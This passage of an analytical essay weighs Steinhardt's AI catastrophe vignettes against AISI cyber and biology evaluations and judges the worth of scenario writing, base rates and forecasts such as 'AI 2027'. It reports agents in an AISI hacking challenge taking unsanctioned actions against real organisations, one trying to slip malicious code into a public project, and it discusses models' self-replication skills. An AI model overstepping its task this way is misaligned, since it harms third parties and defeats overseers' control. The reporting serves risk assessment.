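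His post doesn't name any expert he consulted about the business scenario. The scenario may therefore rank high partly because nobody with the relevant knowledge looked for flaws in it. A robotics engineer might have asked how the cost of autonomous robots could fall by several orders of magnitude. A security specialist might have asked how a weapon could go unnoticed in hundreds of millions of them. Steinhardt answers the second question by arguing that whoever hides a flaw has more freedom than whoever looks for it, and he points out that the public learned of a back door in Yahoo's servers only many years later. But outsiders had no access to Yahoo's servers, whereas any rival firm could buy one of the robots and take it apart.

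The ranking is easier to defend if it applies to broad types of risk, since companies could give too much power to ruthless AI systems without any armed robots. But the virus scenario should then be judged as a broad type of risk too. It came last even though the biologists, who doubted the exact story, thought other routes to a deadly virus were more feasible. Judging both scenarios this way would probably narrow the gap between them.

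Steinhardt's conclusion about misuse and misalignment does not depend on the business scenario, because the physics scenario could still happen if people solved misuse, and the virus scenario could still happen if they solved misalignment. However, these are the two scenarios he found least plausible.

### Cyberattacks since 2023

The security researcher's doubts now look weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons for hacking tasks much as METR does, but at a success rate of 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Epoch AI likewise put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on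 a combination of about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. But these networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with initial access. The results suggest that a model can sustain a long attack, which both hacking scenarios require, but the success rate against well-defended systems could be far lower.

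Attackers do not have to wait long for models they can run privately. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best models anyone can download four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Once developers release such a model, they cannot monitor its users or withdraw it. A government like the one in the cyberattack vignette could therefore get a fairly strong model without a developer's permission. Defenders can get the same models, though, and have already used recent ones to find flaws in their software. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September and detected no rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Such a poll would detect a wave of ordinary cybercrime but could easily miss a few attacks on carefully chosen targets.

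AISI's *Incident Report* also provides new evidence on whether a system would attempt something like this. It describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July. AISI found no resulting harm.

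This resembles the cyberattack vignette, in which an attack on one defined target spreads to others. The resemblance is limited because the agents did not spread copies of themselves, and AISI had made misbehaviour more likely by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the rules. However, agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cyber evaluations.

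### Self-replication and biology

Evidence that models can copy themselves is older and weaker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success on tests of self-replication skills, such as obtaining computing power without human help, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI cautions that models have improved at these skills only in controlled, simplified environments, and it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. The cyberattack scenario requires only the skills, because attackers train the model to copy itself, but the physics scenario also requires the model to try spontaneously.

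In biology, models have become much better at giving the kind of help that the terrorists get in the virus vignette. AISI found them up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It also asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

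Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but the 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with AI, which is 2.7 times as many. Transformer also quotes a finding from the same report that is more worrying for the vignette, that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Steinhardt had expected a lack of practical knowledge to hold the terrorists back, and this finding suggests that AI can supply some of that knowledge.

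The virus in the vignette is also new, and developers treat help with new weapons as a separate danger. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the models as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that they fell short of its threshold for new ones, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The terrorists in the vignette have a stolen model but few people and little equipment. The biologists' main objection would still apply, because better advice does not give the terrorists a way to test a virus on people.

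## What scenario writing can and cannot show

A month after publishing the vignettes, Steinhardt wrote in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023) that stories convey concrete risks well but are "a bad way to predict the future". Most are too specific to be probable, he argued, and they tend to have short, simple chains of causes, while real disasters usually have several causes at once. On the leading theory of the Black Death, for example, a changing climate drove rodents out of the mountains of Asia and towards people, and famine had already weakened Europe's population when the plague arrived. Steinhardt's own virus vignette has a single cause, a terrorist group with a stolen model.

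### Counting past catastrophes

Steinhardt instead started from base rates. A base rate is how often a kind of event has occurred in a set of past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. He took the deadliest wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour from Wikipedia's lists and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Frequency fell in proportion to the share of people killed, so the rate for events that kill 10% is about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

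He then added 10 percentage points for AI, which makes about 15%. Two thirds of that estimate therefore comes from his judgement about AI and the rest from history. He promised to justify the figure in his next post, but the December post gives only qualitative reasons. Past catastrophes came from large natural events, from self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, and from coordinated groups of people. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, and developers could probably train it to coordinate better than people do. However, no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe by his measure.

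Even that third is less certain than it looks. A rate of 0.2% a year means one event every five centuries, so the 5% depends on very few cases and on extrapolation from smaller ones. Steinhardt also suspects that older records are incomplete. There have also been unusually few catastrophes since about 1960. His wider list, of events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, includes nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second.

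Estimates of extinction risk based on historical rates depend almost entirely on the reference class. Steinhardt also looked at other species, which last about a million years on average. Applied to humans, that rate gives a 0.0025% chance of extinction in 25 years. Extending his pattern for human death tolls to 100% would give 0.5%, or 200 times as much. He does neither calculation, and the second can't be right, because it implies that humanity should die out about every 5,000 years. Historical rates can help estimate the chance of another great famine or war, but they are of very little use for the worst outcomes in the vignettes.

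The base rates also count only deaths. In two of the vignettes, people permanently lose their digital devices or control of most of the world's resources. Either could happen without 1% of humanity dying, in which case it would not appear in Steinhardt's data. The 15% also can't replace the 3% to 20% he gave the vignettes, because those estimates concern only feasibility.

### The cost of detail

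Steinhardt's complaint that stories are too specific follows from the conjunction rule, under which several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the whole story has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Adding a sixth step at 70% would lower that to 12%.

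Adding detail to a scenario often makes people think it is more likely. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a conference for professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The average estimate was 0.14% for the first question and 0.47% for the second. But the second outcome can't be more likely than the first, since every case of the second is also a case of the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it seem more likely. A vignette also gives reasons for an event that readers would otherwise find hard to imagine.

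The usual defence is that a vignette stands for a class of events. The curious user could have asked about chemistry, and the model could have broken into a different data centre. If a story has 50 mutually exclusive variants, each with a 0.2% chance, the class has a 10% chance. Steinhardt relied on this reasoning when he estimated the probability of "something like" each scenario.

This defence fails when all the variants share a doubtful step. Every version of the virus vignette needs a new virus that works in people, and the terrorists can't test one on people. If there is a 5% chance that they could manage without testing, the whole class can't be more than 5% likely, however many variants it contains. The defence also gives a scenario too much credit when the class is very wide. Companies may well hand too much power to ruthless AI systems, but a story about armed household robots is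 hardly evidence that they will. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on how competition affects models.

### Looking for the weak link

An unlikely scenario can still be useful for testing an argument, because its author has to say how each step would happen and a specialist can then dispute a particular step. This is how Steinhardt lowered his estimate of the risk.

Kokotajlo describes the same benefit in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He says some possibilities stop making sense when one tries to write them down, while others turn out to be more plausible than they seemed. Writing also led him to questions he would not otherwise have asked, such as what chatbots would come to believe about their own place in the world. He thinks people who argue about abstractions like "fast" and "slow" progress would misunderstand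 each other less if each wrote out a story.

When writing a story makes it seem less plausible than the author expected, that result deserves more trust than the opposite one. A hole in the plot is usually a fact the author had overlooked. But when every step makes sense, vivid detail may only have made the story seem more likely, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters. Steinhardt's estimate went down, so the vividness of his stories can't explain the change.

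### Listing events before pricing them

Nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) treat thinking of such events as the main purpose of scenarios. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those that "God alone knows", and they want institutions to keep moving events from the last group into the second.

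Their model is a US government programme for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has ever happened. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeating procedure:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
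3. The agency combines these estimates with data on events that have really happened, publishes the result and writes another story.

The expected loss from a risk is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. Suppose underwriters expect a catastrophe once in 100 years, with damage of $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who didn't write scenarios might still have thought of this risk, say with a probability of 20%. On average, such analysts would miss 80% of the expected loss, or $400 million a year. (These figures are invented, but the calculation is the one in the paper.)

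Separating writers from underwriters is meant to protect against alarm. Someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe convincing is badly placed to judge how likely it is, while an underwriter can read the story sceptically and give it a frequency near zero. Steinhardt consulted specialists, but he both wrote the stories and set the probabilities.

However, Carpenter and colleagues assume much of this benefit. They assume that underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero and that, in the case where separation helps, their errors about frequency shrink as the catastrophe gets larger. If vivid stories frighten underwriters too, both assumptions are wrong. They consider this possibility and find that an analyst who ignored the story could then do better. The Atlanta exercise is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because insurers mainly had to estimate losses, and it is much easier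 to estimate the damage from a given bomb than how often someone will set one off.

The amount of detail is another difficulty. The Atlanta story gives a date, a time and a wind speed, and the chance of exactly that attack is practically nil. Underwriters have to price a class of attacks, so somebody has to decide how wide the class is. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details an underwriter needs. But detail is clearly useful for showing where someone could intervene. In another of their stories, a terrorist asks an AI model to help make a nerve agent and then spreads it on the New York subway. The story includes the request to the model, so readers can see that monitoring for such requests and warning the security services is one way to intervene.

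### Scenarios as predictions

Kokotajlo's record is the best evidence that scenario writing can produce accurate predictions. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the scenario's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The evaluation's totals contain an addition error, and the corrected totals are below.

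| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. A single grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the grader counted Kokotajlo's estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP among the most impressive predictions. Kokotajlo also expected developers to improve models by letting them run longer before answering, which is roughly what happened in 2025.

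The wrong predictions were mostly about society and industry. The chip shortage didn't ease in 2024, and excitement about AI didn't fade. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He had expected it to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups. The grader also had the impression that the technical predictions did better than the social ones. This matters for the vignettes because their endings depend on how governments, companies and the public would respond to an attack.

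Kokotajlo's story as a whole was false, as one would expect from the conjunction rule, but most of its parts were at least partly right. This may be due more to how he forecast the parts than to putting them in a narrative. He says he extrapolated existing trends and asked what the obvious next step would be, which is close to Steinhardt's first-order forecasting. He also says he was lucky with the exact years. People tend to grade old stories that turned out well, so his record is probably better than a typical scenario writer's.

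His next scenario, "AI 2027", written with several co-authors and published in April 2025, describes AI's development month by month up to the arrival of superhuman systems. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if each prediction is given equal weight instead of each category. It found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

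The forecasters were grading their own work, but an outside assessment reached a similar result. In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. The forecasters later raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90% of the scenario's, and Todd (2026) uses the same figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

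Because of that figure, Todd ranked the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, ahead of many conventional ones. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027" underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

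Analysts can also use a detailed, dated scenario to compare the pace of actual events with the predicted pace and adjust the later dates accordingly. If events moved at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the measured pace can shift within months. In February, AI's acceleration of research was one of the measures that lagged behind the scenario. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was accelerating progress by an amount the scenario did not predict until five months later.

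None of this tests the catastrophic part of "AI 2027", which is set in the future. A good record on revenue and benchmarks is some reason to trust the authors' forecasts of AI capabilities a year ahead, but much less reason to trust their predictions of what a superhuman system would do.

### Several futures at once

A single storyline with dates is easy to check against events, but it is also easy to mistake for the future its authors expect. "AI 2027" described the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Readers are less likely to mistake Steinhardt's four vignettes for a forecast, because they describe different routes to catastrophe. But the vignettes have no dates, so no event in 2026 could show that they were wrong.

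*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five futures. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The scenarios combine six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how far countries cooperate. They are meant for testing whether a policy would work in very different circumstances.

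For the first version, in 2023, officials combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, to get 32 combinations. They removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative. Probability was not a criterion in the vote, and the new edition explicitly excludes the likelihood of each scenario from its scope.

| Scenarios | Storylines | Dates | Probabilities |
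|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's vignettes | 4 | None | 3% to 20% each, for feasibility |
| "AI 2027" | 1 main storyline | Month by month | None for the whole story |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | 5 | Outcomes by 2030 | Deliberately left out |

Leaving out probabilities avoids the conjunction problem, since nobody is claiming that any of the five scenarios will happen. Officials don't need probabilities to justify a policy that works in all five. But many policies help in one scenario and cost money in the others, so officials have to decide how seriously to take each one. Without estimates, they may be tempted to treat all five as equally likely, which nobody has argued for.

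### Probabilities without precedents

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can come from the frequency of similar events in the past, or from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. Human extinction by AI has no suitable set of past events to compare it with and no such theory. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which nobody can check for events that happen once or never.

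This objection is strong against Steinhardt's extra 10 points and the 3% to 20%. It also applies to the underwriters in *Dark Speculation*. Insurers use claims data to correct their estimates of ordinary cyber risks, but there are none for catastrophes that have never happened, so using underwriters doesn't supply the missing feedback.

Relying on base rates instead of scenarios is also risky. Carpenter and colleagues warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Mathematics offers a recent example of how the past can mislead people about AI. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The base rate for such an event was zero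 until September 2026, when OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems.

That example shows only that unprecedented things sometimes happen. Most of the unprecedented things people can imagine never happen, and a writer can invent catastrophes much faster than anyone can investigate them. Steinhardt's method of looking for what past catastrophes had in common is a reasonable way to decide which stories are worth investigating. It favours stories about things that copy themselves or act in coordinated groups, as the AI systems do in the physics and cyberattack vignettes. It can't be used to estimate how probable those stories are, but a security researcher can investigate whether a model could run on hacked computers without knowing that probability.
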